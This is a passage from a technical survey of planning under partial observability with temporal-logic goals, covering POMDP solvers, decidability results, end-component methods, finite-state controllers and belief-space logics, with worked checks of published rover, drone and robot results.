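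Bouton and colleagues use the SARSOP solver, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on V*. It explores a tree of beliefs that the agent could reach from its starting belief by acting well, and chooses which to explore next using the gap between the bounds. Lowering the upper bound at one belief can also lower it at neighbouring beliefs, because V* is convex and so never rises above a straight line between two known upper bounds. In the example with one reading, suppose the solver has shown that the value at b = 0.5 is at most 0.8. The value at b = 1 is at most 1, so the value at b = 0.75, halfway between them, is at most 0.9. The true value there is 0.8. SARSOP stops when the two bounds at the starting belief are closer than a chosen precision. The policy it returns achieves at least the lower bound if the model is right.

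### The rover's results

Bouton and colleagues ran SARSOP on three sizes of the rock problem with a precision of 0.001. The numbers of states and actions imply that these had two, three and eight rocks, though the paper does not report the counts.

| Rocks | States before the product | Ceiling 1 − 2^(−k) | Find a good rock and exit: lower bound | Also never take a bad rock: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
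| 2 | 65 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.865 |
| 8 | 12,545 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.979 |

The largest model took less than 90 seconds for either formula. For G ¬bad alone, the solver returned a probability of 1 with a single alpha vector.

The printed lower bound of 0.879 for three rocks is impossible if each rock is good with probability one half, because the maximum is then 0.875. A different prior shared by all the rocks would not explain it, since a prior high enough to allow 0.879 would also put the two-rock maximum above 0.75, outside the printed bounds. The most likely causes are a misprint or some other difference in the three-rock model.

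The upper bounds are also off, but these are too low. For "find a good rock and exit", the printed upper bounds are about 0.749 for two rocks and 0.991 for eight, both below what a rover achieves by sampling every rock.

In the standard problem, the rover can avoid bad rocks without lowering its best possible chance of success, so the drop from 0.749 to 0.744 should not be attributed to that requirement. The sensor is perfect when the rover stands on a rock, and neither driving nor sensing carries a penalty. The rover can visit each rock, check it on the spot, take the first good one and leave, which satisfies all three requirements with probability 1 − 2^(−k), the same maximum as before. Even if the sensor sometimes erred at close range, repeated readings would bring the rover arbitrarily close to that maximum, as long as the errors were independent. Avoiding bad rocks would lower the maximum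 if the errors persisted across readings, as with the glare on the door.

Discounting may explain part of the discrepancy. The paper sets the discount factor to 1, but the example output of POMDPModelChecking.jl shows a factor of 0.999, and its alpha vectors include the first three powers of that factor (0.999, 0.998001 and 0.997003). In that example the rocks are at (3,1) and (2,3). If the rover starts at (1,1) and leaves over the right-hand edge, it can check the nearer rock, take it and exit in 6 steps. If that rock is bad, it needs 11 steps in total to take the other one and exit. The discounted value is 0.5 × 0.999^6 + 0.25 × 0.999^11 = 0.744, which matches the printed figure. But the same discount would keep the value for "find a good rock and exit" below 0.747, so it does not explain the 0.749. It cannot explain the 0.879 either, because discounting only lowers values.

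Bouton and colleagues also checked a policy by simulating a robot on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot can slip when it moves, and its position readings are noisy. It must visit two kinds of cell while avoiding a third. SARSOP's lower bound on the probability of success was 0.904, and the success rate over 10,000 simulated runs settled close to that. The simulation used the same model as the solver, so it tests the calculation but not the assumptions about the sensor.

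SARSOP failed on a smaller model than the eight-rock one. In this model, a drone must cross a grid to the far corner before a ground agent detects it, and the drone sees the agent only within the three-by-three area around itself. On a five-by-five grid, SARSOP reached its target precision of 0.01 in under two minutes. On a seven-by-seven grid, with 2,402 states, it ran out of memory after three and a half hours, with a lower bound of 0.94 and a gap of 0.019. It had generated 41,799 alpha vectors, compared with fewer than 400 for the eight-rock problem. Bouton and colleagues attribute the difference to the rover always knowing where it is and being unsure only about a few fixed facts, whereas the drone must spread its belief over every cell where the agent could have gone.

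### Grids, thresholds and continuous states

Earlier work covered the space of beliefs with a regular grid. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) implemented this in PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and applied it to computer security and task scheduling. A grid is simple, but it grows very quickly as it gets finer. If every probability in a belief must be a multiple of 1/m, a model with 12,545 states has about 79 million grid points for m = 2 and about 330 billion for m = 3. Almost all of them are beliefs the rover could never hold. On a three-by-three grid world, Bouton and colleagues found that the grid method took far longer than SARSOP to reach the same precision. The earlier work also assumed the agent can observe the labels.

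Sometimes the formula is a constraint rather than the objective. In *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023) maximise an ordinary reward, such as fuel efficiency, while keeping the satisfaction probability above a threshold. Their formulas are in LTLf, so a simple finite automaton is enough for the product model. The method adds to the reward a weighted bonus for satisfying the formula, solves the resulting POMDP with SARSOP, then raises the weight if the policy misses the threshold and lowers it if the policy exceeds it. The result is a mixture of the policies found during these adjustments, from which the agent draws one at random before it starts. The threshold applies to the mixture as a whole, so an individual policy in it may fall short.

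All these methods assume finitely many states, but a real rover's position is continuous. In *Temporal Logic Control of POMDPs via Label-based Stochastic Simulation Relations*, Haesaert, Nilsson and colleagues (2018) replace the continuous belief model with a finite one and measure how much the two can differ. Where the finite model leaves the label uncertain, they allow several labels. Their method compensates for these differences when computing a policy, so the resulting probability of satisfying the specification is a lower bound for the original system. They demonstrate the method on a Mars exploration task, with formulas about the rover's belief.

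### What current solvers achieve

SARSOP was designed for discounted rewards, but the probability of eventually reaching a goal is undiscounted. In *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) show that with a discount factor below 1, the solver's upper bound is no longer an upper bound on the satisfaction probability. In one of their tests, an agent that cannot see its position must cross a twenty-by-twenty grid without hitting an obstacle. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.78, but SARSOP's bounds were 0.03 and 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.95. With a factor of 0.999, its upper bound was still too low, at 0.72. When they moved the factor to within 10^(−16) of 1, the bounds stayed at 0 and 1 until the time limit.

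Without discounting, loops can keep upper bounds from falling. Suppose the agent can go back and forth between two beliefs, each with an upper bound of 1. Updating either belief's bound uses the other's bound and returns 1 again, so neither bound ever falls, even though going back and forth never reaches the goal.

Ho and colleagues avoid this by periodically recomputing the upper bounds over all the beliefs explored so far. They keep the upper bounds at the edge of the explored region, reset the rest to their lower bounds, and let the values rise until they settle. This prevents a loop from sustaining a high value by itself. The upper bound may never converge, but they prove that the lower bound converges to the optimum if some optimal policy needs only finite memory.

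They compared their solver with five others, including the model checkers PRISM and Storm, and SAYNT, which combines Storm with a search over finite-state controllers. The table gives the best bounds that any of the six found.

| Task | States | Best lower bound | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock sampling | 6,553 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Twenty-by-twenty grid with obstacles | 401 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
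| Drone that sees an obstacle within distance 2 | 1,226 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| Drone that sees an obstacle within distance 1 | 1,226 | 0.890 | 0.942 |
| Robot that must refuel on a twenty-by-twenty grid | 6,834 | 0.328 | 0.999 |

On rock sampling, their solver proved the value of 0.75 in under three seconds using 770 beliefs. Storm reached only 0.63 after 20 minutes and two million beliefs. On the drone tasks, SAYNT gave the best lower bounds and a separate method that computes only upper bounds gave the best upper bounds, so a user would have to run both methods to get both.

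Storm does much better on other models. The board game without theft has 22,469 states, and Volk and colleagues report lower and upper bounds that agree to five decimal places, at 0.63135. This equals the value for players who see everything, because players who remember their moves can work out how much fruit is left. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) also reports that Storm quickly found good policies on some benchmarks, while PAYNT, the controller search used in SAYNT, slowed sharply as the problems grew. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses SAYNT as its baseline because SAYNT handles the largest models.

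The number of states is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, and a recent theorem gives a better one. No algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in every POMDP, and the bounds from PRISM and Storm need not converge in general. But Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues prove in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) that an algorithm can do so to any precision if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. In such a model, the set of states the agent considers possible never grows. Rock sampling meets the condition because the rover's moves always succeed and a rock changes only when the rover samples it. The drone task doesn't meet it, because when the ground agent is out of view, it moves at random and the observation "not visible" fits several new positions, so each step can add to the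 places where it might be.

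## Tasks that must hold forever, and a small model on which a standard method fails

By the time the rover's run ends at the exit, it has either satisfied or violated its formula. A patrol robot's run has no such endpoint, because under GF A the robot must visit A infinitely often, and under FG A it must eventually stay there forever. Bouton and colleagues state their method for all of LTL, including formulas like these. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave a few-state model on which the method fails.

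### End components when the agent sees its state

When the agent sees the true state, a planner can handle endless tasks by looking for end components, which are sets of states where the agent can stay forever. Each state in an end component has some allowed actions. These actions never lead out of the set, and they can take the agent from any state in the set to any other. An agent that keeps trying all of them visits every state in the set infinitely often with probability 1.

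If the set contains a state labelled A, the agent can satisfy GF A from anywhere in it. For FG A, the planner removes all states without A and then looks for end components among the rest. For other formulas, it searches the product model, where the automaton's acceptance condition specifies which states must be visited infinitely often and which may be visited only finitely often. An end component is accepting if the agent can meet this condition while staying inside it.

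Under any policy, the states that the agent visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. The highest satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. A planner can compute this in time polynomial in the size of the product model. If a robot has a 0.9 chance of reaching a loop that passes A through a door, and otherwise falls down a stairwell, it can satisfy GF A with probability 0.9.

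End components can also show that a task is impossible. In the slippery grid world that Bouton and colleagues used as a test, random slips can carry the robot from any cell to any other, so the whole grid is a single end component, including the forbidden cell C. Under every policy the robot eventually enters C, so G ¬C has probability 0.

To extend the method to POMDPs, Bouton and colleagues compute the product model's accepting end components from its transitions alone, as if the agent could see everything. They call the states in these components success states and use them as the goal set, with the same reward as for the rover. They state as a theorem that the optimal value then equals the maximum satisfaction probability for every LTL formula and every belief.

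They note that the agent cannot observe whether it has reached an end component, but argue that its belief captures how confident it can be that it has. However, the proof relies on the claim that the formula holds with probability 1 from any success state. This is true if the agent can see which state it is in, but an agent that can't needs a single policy that works in every state it might be in.

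### Two states that need different actions

In the counterexample of Zhou and colleagues, an agent with actions a and c must visit s2 or s3 infinitely often. With full observability, there are two accepting end components. In {s2, s5}, the agent can repeat a. In {s0, s3}, it must alternate between c in s0 and a in s3. But s0 and s3 produce the same observation, and playing c in s3 leads to a trap. No policy succeeds with probability 1 from a belief that covers both. All four states are success states, so a and c are equally good under the reward at the start, although only c is optimal.

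The error can be large even in a simpler case. Suppose a robot must recharge infinitely often at a dock that needs either setting a or setting c, with equal probability. The wrong setting destroys the battery, and the robot cannot tell which one the dock needs. Both kinds of dock count as success states, so the method computes a success probability of 1, but the robot's best chance is 0.5.

In effect, the method applies the belief-weighted average over fully informed agents on arrival. The value it computes is still an upper bound on the satisfaction probability, as long as the success states include every accepting end component. But SARSOP's lower bound no longer guarantees anything about the formula, because it bounds this value rather than the satisfaction probability.

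### Which formulas escape the problem

A formula such as ¬A U B is settled once B occurs. It then holds whatever the agent does, so the agent needs no shared policy and the reward is correct. The same is true of "find a good rock and exit" when the run ends at the exit. The counterexample does not apply to any of the results that Bouton and colleagues report. Their reachability tasks are settled at a finite step, a rover can satisfy G ¬bad by standing still, whatever the rocks are like, and G ¬C on the slippery grid has no success states.

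A finite run can violate G ¬A but never satisfy it, so success states can mislead here. The planner can do without them by minimising the probability of ever reaching A and subtracting the result from 1. For G ¬A ∧ F B, it can give a reward of 1 for reaching B without having visited A, and −1 if A occurs afterwards. The total reward is then 1 exactly when the run satisfies the formula.

No such rewriting works for GF A or FG A in general, because no finite part of a run can prove or refute them. Reasoning with end components remains sound only if the agent can tell which state it is in once it reaches one, or if one policy works for every state it might be in.

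### Success that leaks away

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difficulty to probability leaking out of the belief. Suppose, for example, that action a does nothing in s0 and moves the agent from s3 to s0 with probability one half, while action c moves it from s0 to s3. If the agent starts in s3, plays a for k steps and then plays c, the chance that it is still in s3 when it plays c, and so falls into the trap, is 2^(−k).

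If k is fixed, the agent takes the same small risk infinitely often and ends up in the trap with probability 1. If it waits 10 steps before the first c, 11 before the second and so on, its chance of never falling in is

(1 − 2^(−10)) × (1 − 2^(−11)) × …,

or about 0.998. A longer first wait brings this as close to 1 as we like, but never to 1. The agent also has to count its crossings, so it needs unlimited memory. With any finite memory, its chance of success is 0.

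*On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2008) uses an automaton with this structure to show that the exact transition probabilities matter. Let λ be the probability that *a* leaves the agent in s3, and suppose the agent waits one step twice, two steps four times, three steps eight times, and so on. This schedule has a positive probability of success if λ is below one half and zero probability otherwise. By contrast, when the agent sees the state, whether an LTL formula can hold with positive probability depends only on which transitions are possible. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2009) notes that an algorithm can answer such questions about GF and FG in polynomial time.

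### What an algorithm can decide

The hardest question is whether some policy succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can answer it in every case, even when the task is only to reach a goal. The same holds for avoiding bad states. Approximation does not help either. Even if we know that either some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every policy succeeds with probability at most 0.01, no algorithm can always determine which is true.

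Baier and colleagues proved that two questions about probability 0 or 1 are also undecidable when policies may have unlimited memory: whether GF A can hold with positive probability, and whether FG A can hold with probability 1. Their proof replaces the fixed λ with the failure probability of an arbitrary plan, so an algorithm for these questions would also solve the problem of Madani and colleagues. However, they proved that it is decidable whether GF A can hold with probability 1.

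*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) collects the known results and adds results for finite-memory policies. The table shows whether an algorithm can decide if a suitable policy exists, with the usual names for the acceptance conditions in brackets. A parity condition gives each state a number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Parity conditions can express any LTL formula.

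| Task | Probability 1, unlimited memory | Probability above 0, unlimited memory | Either question, finite memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A (safety) | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| eventually A (reachability) | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| infinitely often A (Büchi) | decidable | undecidable | decidable |
| eventually always A (coBüchi) | undecidable | decidable | decidable |
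| any LTL formula (parity) | undecidable | undecidable | decidable |

Deciding "eventually A with positive probability" takes polynomial time. The other decidable problems are EXPTIME-complete, so they take exponential time in the worst case. The threshold question is undecidable for every row, even with finite memory. With unlimited memory, the question of whether policies can get arbitrarily close to probability 1, as the agent with growing waits does, is also undecidable for every row except safety.

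The finite-memory column is encouraging because any controller we can build has finite memory. But the memory may have to be very large. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if some finite amount of memory is enough, then 2^(3d|S|) memory states are enough, where d is the number of priorities in the parity condition. For a Büchi condition on a ten-state product model, this bound is 2^60, or about 10^18. Even reachability can require exponentially many memory states.

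### Why certainty depends only on the belief support

A policy's satisfaction probability from a belief b is the average of its satisfaction probabilities from the individual states, weighted by b. Since no probability exceeds 1, this average can equal 1 only if the policy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the belief support. The policy then also succeeds with probability 1 from any other belief with the same support. With two states in the support, for example, the weights could be 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.999 and 0.001.

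This argument works for any formula, yet the FG question is undecidable, so the argument cannot explain decidability by itself. For GF A, we also know that if some policy succeeds with probability 1, then so does one that chooses its actions based only on the current belief support. There are finitely many supports, so an algorithm can search through them.

Baier and colleagues' decision procedure turns GF A into a task with an end. They change the model so that after each visit to A, the run stops at a new final state with probability one half. The agent then reaches the final state with probability 1 exactly when, in the original model, it would visit A infinitely often with probability 1. Whether it can do this depends only on the supports. If the agent has some chance of reaching the final state from every support that can arise, the smallest of these chances is above 0 because there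 are finitely many supports, so repeated attempts succeed with probability 1.

For FG A, the belief support is not always enough to choose actions. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with six hidden states, X, X′, Y, Y′, Z and Z′, that all look alike. The agent must eventually stop visiting Y and Y′. Its belief support is the full set of six whatever it does, so a policy based on the support can only repeat action a, repeat action b, or choose at random with fixed probabilities. All three policies keep returning to Y and Y′ forever. Alternating a and b succeeds with probability 1. If the agent starts in step with the alternation, it moves between X and X′ or between Z and Z′ and never visits Y or Y′. Otherwise it passes through Y or Y′, and each visit has a one-half chance of putting it in step. Alternating requires only one bit of memory, but the support does not provide it.

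Because only supports matter, the answer does not change if a sensor misses 30% of hazards instead of the 10% the model assumes. Chatterjee and colleagues count this robustness among the reasons for studying questions about probability 1. The drawback is that a sensor that can err in both directions never removes a state from the belief support, so in the door example, no number of "clear" readings makes crossing safe with probability 1.

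### Rewarding what a single policy can guarantee

The method of Zhou and colleagues combines certainty on part of the belief with the ordinary probabilities of the rest. A winning support is a set of states from which one support-based policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, whichever of those states is the true one. If the agent's belief also includes other states, it can still commit to that policy, and it will succeed at least when the true state is in the winning support. The reward for a belief is the largest probability that it assigns to any one winning support contained in its own support:

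R(b) = max over winning supports Θ ⊆ Supp(b) of b(Θ).

The maximum is essential because different states may need different actions to win. In one of the paper's examples, action a wins from s3 and s4, and action c wins from s6. Suppose the belief assigns these states probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and gives the remaining 0.1 to s5. Adding the probabilities of all the winnable states would give 0.9, but no policy wins from all three, so the reward is max(0.3 + 0.2, 0.4) = 0.5. For the robot with the unknown dock, the rule gives 0.5, which is correct. For the door after one "clear", it gives 0.986.

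An agent can often do better by acting before it commits. In another of their examples, the belief assigns probability 0.1 to a winning support, but playing action a once raises this to 0.73. The planner therefore maximises the expected reward at the moment of commitment. Zhou and colleagues prove that this maximum is a lower bound on the best satisfaction probability.

How tight the bound is depends on the model. In the six-state example, {X, Z′} is a winning support if the next action is a. If the agent starts with equal belief in all six states and alternates for 20 steps before committing, the bound is above 0.999. For the leaking agent with growing waits, no winning support exists, so the bound is 0 even though the agent's chance of success can be as close to 1 as we like.

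There can be exponentially many supports, so the method searches only those that overlap an accepting end component of the fully observed model, where every satisfying run must end up. It then looks for end components among these supports. It is not enough for a support to contain an accepting state, because the agent may never be in that state. If some support in a component consists entirely of accepting states, the component passes. Otherwise, the method pairs every support with each hidden state in it and checks that success is possible with probability 1 from every pair.

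The planner chooses actions with partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which builds a tree of possible action and observation sequences by simulating sampled hidden states, and runs more simulations on promising branches. Zhou and colleagues store the belief support at each node, computed exactly from the sequence. Where a node's support contains a winning support, they add "commit to this winning support" as an extra action. Its reward is 1 if the sampled state lies in the winning support and 0 if not, so the average reward estimates b(Θ). These extra actions do not depend on POMCP, and a solver such as SARSOP could use them too.

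### From the toy model to 43,200 states

Zhou and colleagues first compare methods on a toy model with actions left, right and down. The agent must visit s3 or s8 infinitely often and never enter s2 or s7. The only winning support is {s8}. Their planner chooses right, down, down, left and down, which takes the agent through s3 and leads to a belief of 0.8 in s8 and 0.2 in s7. It then commits to the policy for s8, so the agent satisfies the task with probability at least 0.8.

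The method of Bouton and colleagues counts s3 as a success state, so it stops planning there and reports a success probability of 1. From s3 the agent still needs to go down and then left, but the stored plans never include left as a way to continue, so the policy's actual probability of success is 0.

The benchmarks include a grid world in which each move fails with probability 0.2. One task is to reach goal 1 without entering a trap, and a stricter one is to visit goal 1 infinitely often without entering a trap.

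| Grid | Product states (looser task / stricter task) | Reach goal 1 | Visit goal 1 infinitely often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 300 / 200 | 0.689 | 0.726 |
| 50 × 50 | 7,500 / 5,000 | 0.334 | 0.530 |
| 100 × 100 | 30,000 / 20,000 | 0.272 | 0.308 |
| 120 × 120 | 43,200 / 28,800 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

For the largest product model, computing the winning supports and planning each took about three minutes on a single processor thread, which is fast for a model of this size. Every run that satisfies the stricter task also satisfies the looser one, so the probabilities in the third column should be at least as high as those in the fourth, but they are lower on every grid. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the looser task's larger automaton, which has three states instead of two, so its product model needs more simulations and a deeper search. On the largest grid, an agent would do better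 at the looser task by following the policy for the stricter one.

The low values on large grids therefore partly reflect the limits of the search. On the largest grid, a simulation counts as a failure if it has not reached a winning support after 250 steps. Crossing that grid from corner to corner would take about 300 steps on average, so if the goal is that far away, most simulations would end too early. In rock sampling, the probability for the task of finding a good rock and staying there shows a similar drop, from 0.455 on a five-by-five grid to 0.003 on a seven-by-seven one, although both have two rocks.

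So a low number is weak evidence that a task is hard. The numbers are also sampled estimates of the lower bound, although the winning supports are exact. On the toy model, the planner's estimate rose from 0.77 at the start of the run to 0.80 by the end.

A third grid task requires the agent to avoid traps and to visit goal 1 at some point after every visit to goal 2. The method finds a probability of 1 on every grid in less than 0.3 seconds of planning. This formula allows the agent to stay away from both goals forever.

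### Finite-state controllers

Another approach limits the policy's memory from the start. *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, 2020) uses a controller with a fixed set of internal states. After each observation, the controller draws its next internal state and action from a probability distribution that depends on the observation and its current internal state, without computing a belief.

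Once the controller is fixed, it and the product model form a finite Markov chain. Every run of the chain eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. The satisfaction probability is the probability of entering a recurrent class that meets the acceptance condition. This avoids the problem of conflicting actions, because the probability is computed for a policy that the agent can follow. The probability is exact for that controller and a lower bound on what the best policy can achieve.

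Finding a good controller is much harder than evaluating one. Ahmadi and colleagues treat the controller's probabilities as unknowns in an optimisation problem, which they relax to make it easier to solve. Their algorithm improves the controller step by step and can add internal states to it. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and keep the best controller found so far, but that controller may be far from optimal.

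Zhou and colleagues object that such searches find only local optima, that the results depend heavily on the number of internal states, and that finding the smallest sufficient number is undecidable. They also consider random actions undesirable in safety-critical systems, where engineers want reproducible behaviour. On their toy model, a deterministic controller with one internal state has no chance of success.

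However, that is the weakest possible baseline. The successful policy on the toy model is a fixed list of five actions followed by alternating right and down, so a deterministic controller with seven internal states would also achieve 0.8. In the six-state example of Chatterjee and colleagues, a controller with two internal states succeeds with probability 1, which no support-based policy can do. Finite memory does become an obstacle in models like the one with growing waits, where every finite-state controller fails with probability 1.

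## Specifications written about beliefs rather than states

The formulas so far have described the hidden true state, so an agent could at best compute the probability of satisfying them. A designer can instead write the formula about the agent's belief, which the agent always knows. Jones and colleagues introduced a logic for such formulas in 2013 and illustrated it with the following example.

Three coins land heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An agent watches repeated flips of one of them and must work out which coin it is. The agent measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s), which is 0 bits when it is certain and 1.58 bits when all three coins are equally likely. It must keep watching until the entropy falls below 0.8 bits, and then name the most likely coin.

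In the run that Jones and colleagues show, this takes four flips. From equal starting beliefs, that is possible only if all four results are the same. Four tails in a row lower the entropy to 1.46, 1.20, 0.94 and then 0.72 bits, and the agent names the 0.25 coin with a belief of 0.83. Whenever entropy is below 0.8 bits, the most likely coin has a probability above 0.75. The run satisfies the rule even if the agent names the wrong coin, because the rule is about the most likely coin, not the true one.

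### Distribution temporal logic

Distribution temporal logic (DTL) has two kinds of basic statement. A state predicate is a set A of states, and it holds when the true state is in A. A belief predicate is a function f from beliefs to numbers, and it holds when f(b) < 0. For example, "the entropy of the belief is below 0.8 bits" is written H(b) − 0.8 < 0.

The 2013 version combines these predicates and their negations with "and", "or", X, U and F. It omits G, so every true formula becomes provably true after finitely many steps. Such formulas are called co-safe. A run is a sequence of pairs (s₀, b₀), (s₁, b₁) and so on. At step i, A holds if sᵢ is in A, f holds if f(bᵢ) < 0, and the operators work as in LTL. The coin rule becomes

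(H(b) ≥ 0.8) U (H(b) < 0.8 ∧ X "the agent has named the likeliest coin"),

where the last part stands for one condition per coin, each comparing that coin's probability with the others'. The formula printed in the paper has no temporal operator in front, so it applies only to the first step. There the entropy is still 1.58 bits, so any behaviour satisfies it.

POCTL*, an earlier logic for hidden Markov models, cannot express this rule. It can compare the probability of a set of hidden runs with a constant, but that probability is a weighted sum of the belief's entries, and entropy cannot be written as such a sum. POCTL* also cannot compare the probabilities of two coins with each other.

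After a run, the log determines every belief and belief predicate, so only the state predicates remain uncertain. The probability that the run satisfied the formula is the total probability, given the log, of the hidden runs that satisfy it when paired with the recorded beliefs. Jones and colleagues list these hidden runs individually. The weights used in the alarm example would give the same answer without this listing, because belief predicates only add known labels. If a formula has no state predicates, its probability after the run is 0 or 1.

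They test the logic on a simulated robot that searches two rooms after a disaster. Each room may be safe or unsafe and may contain a survivor. The robot's safety sensor has a detection rate of 0.8 and its survivor sensor has a detection rate of 0.9, both with a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Attempts to pick someone up fail 40% of the time. The formula requires the robot to carry a survivor to the other room whenever it assigns a probability above 0.9 to one being present and above 0.25 to the room being unsafe. It must do so until its entropy about each room's safety and occupancy is below 0.375 bits and the state predicate that every survivor is in a safe room is true.

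The simulation compares two strategies over 250 runs of 16 steps each:

| Strategy | Average satisfaction probability | Runs that ended with all survivors safe |
|---|---|---|
| Change rooms after every six observations | 0.855 | 86% |
| Change rooms once the entropy for the current room is below 0.3 bits | 0.992 | 91.6% |

The second strategy does better because the robot stays longer in a room when its readings are ambiguous. Jones and colleagues take the similarity between the two columns as evidence that the satisfaction probability is a useful measure of performance. In the second row, however, the columns differ by too much for chance to explain. The formula can hold at an earlier step, but the success rate depends on the last step, so the difference could arise if the robot moved a survivor again after the formula held.

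Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications*, add G to the logic so that it can express safety requirements. To enforce formulas during a run, they translate the state predicate "in A" into "the belief in A is 1". A belief of 1 guarantees that the true state is in A, but an agent whose sensors never rule a state out may be in A for the whole run without its belief in A ever reaching 1.

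### Limits on position uncertainty

For a moving robot, the belief is often a Gaussian distribution, described by a mean x̂ (the best estimate of the state) and a covariance matrix P (the uncertainty of that estimate). *Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vasile, Leahy and colleagues, 2016) defines Gaussian distribution temporal logic (GDTL) for such beliefs. Its predicates are inequalities on x̂ and P, so a formula can require a robot to go to region A and reduce the variance of its position estimate below 0.1 m².

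In their experiment, a wheeled robot moves around a 4.13 by 3.54 metre arena while four fixed cameras track it. It must visit regions A and B infinitely often, use a different corridor in each direction and avoid an obstacle. The trace of P, which is the sum of the variances of its two coordinates and its heading, must stay at or below 0.9 everywhere and 0.6 in the corridors.

Vasile and colleagues plan in a continuous space of beliefs by sampling points in the arena and assigning each a controller that holds the robot nearby until the covariance settles to a known value. Earlier readings then no longer matter, which leaves a finite graph of beliefs. They combine this graph with the specification automaton and look for accepting end components. The approach that failed for the robot with the unknown dock works here because the formula refers only to the robot's belief, which the robot always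 knows.

Computing the policy took 33 seconds, and the robot met the specification in all 24 surveillance cycles. With so few cycles, a true failure rate of up to about 12% per cycle is still plausible. The formula does not directly constrain the robot's true position, because "avoid the obstacle" is a condition on x̂. The limit on P only loosely controls how far the true position is likely to be from x̂. If the trace of P were 0.6 and divided evenly among the coordinates, each coordinate would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres.

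Formulas about uncertainty can make a robot seek information. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot whose sensors are accurate only in well-lit areas. One of their formulas requires it to stay in a region until the trace of P is small, to move slowly whenever the trace is large, and to reach a goal. Another formula only limits the risk of entering forbidden regions, but the planned route still goes through the light, because the planner maximises the margin by which the formula holds and that margin grows as uncertainty shrinks. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) instead uses one controller to reduce uncertainty and another to move the robot towards its goal.

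A planner must predict its future beliefs before it has the measurements that will determine them. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) assumes that every future measurement will equal its predicted value, so the planned mean never shifts in response to measurements. Real measurements will differ from the predictions and shift the mean, so a formula that holds for the planned beliefs can fail for the actual ones.

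### Probability thresholds and the trap with negation

Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian (2022), in *Planning with SiMBA*, use propositions of the form "the robot is in region p with probability above 1 − α". Their labelling function therefore maps beliefs, not true states, to propositions, and an ordinary LTLf automaton can read the labels. To account for sensor readings that are unknown during planning, they add the expected spread of the estimate around the planned path to the estimate's own error. The resulting probability applies before the run starts and is distinct from the one the robot will compute during the run.

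SiMBA first finds a rough route with a simplified model of the robot that still tracks uncertainty, and then searches for a full plan near that route. In the tests, an underwater robot inspects a cave but gets accurate position readings only near the surface, so in a typical plan it goes there to locate itself before it enters the cave. Within 120 seconds, the planner found a plan in all 100 trials for a task with one goal and in 54 for the most complex task. Without the rough route, it found a plan in all 100 trials for the simple task but in only 4 for the complex one. These rates measure how often the planner found a plan, not how often a robot completes its mission.

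Defining a proposition with a probability threshold changes what its negation means. Suppose p is a pit, and "in p" means that the robot is there with probability at least 0.95. The formula G ¬"in p" may look as if it keeps the robot out of the pit, but it only requires the probability to stay below 0.95, so it accepts a plan with a 0.94 chance of being in the pit. To fix this, SiMBA uses a separate proposition, "outside p with probability at least 1 − α". With α = 0.05, requiring this proposition at every step limits the chance of being in the pit at each step to 0.05. When the probability of being in p is between 0.05 and 0.95, neither proposition holds, because the robot's location is too uncertain.

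The mistake is easy to make, and it appears in the paper's own test formulas. Ho and colleagues define o as the proposition "outside the obstacle" and then require G ¬o. Taken literally, this forbids the robot from ever being confident that it is outside the obstacle. They clearly mean G o.

Other logics change how negation works. In PrSTL, the logic of *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015), negating a predicate reverses the inequality inside the probability and keeps the threshold. The negation of "inside with probability above 0.95" is then "outside with probability above 0.95", as intended. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) points out that a predicate and its negation can then both be true. This can happen only if the threshold is below one half. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a 0.5 probability of being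 inside satisfies both. The logic in that paper keeps ordinary negation, which gives only "inside with probability at most 0.95", so its users have to account for the difference themselves.

### Locating a target before landing

Gaussian beliefs don't suit problems where a target may be in one of several separate places. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) uses general POMDPs instead. In its co-safe linear inequality temporal logic (sc-iLTL), each proposition requires a weighted sum of the belief's entries to exceed a constant. The logic can express that one coin is more likely than another, but not that the belief's entropy is below 0.8 bits.

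One example is a drone on a four-by-four grid that must locate a moving target and then fly to a landing zone. Its sensor works only when the target is close, and then reports only the target's rough direction. The drone must assign a probability above 0.9 to one of the 256 hidden states before it lands. Being directly above the target is not enough, because the drone may not know the target is there.

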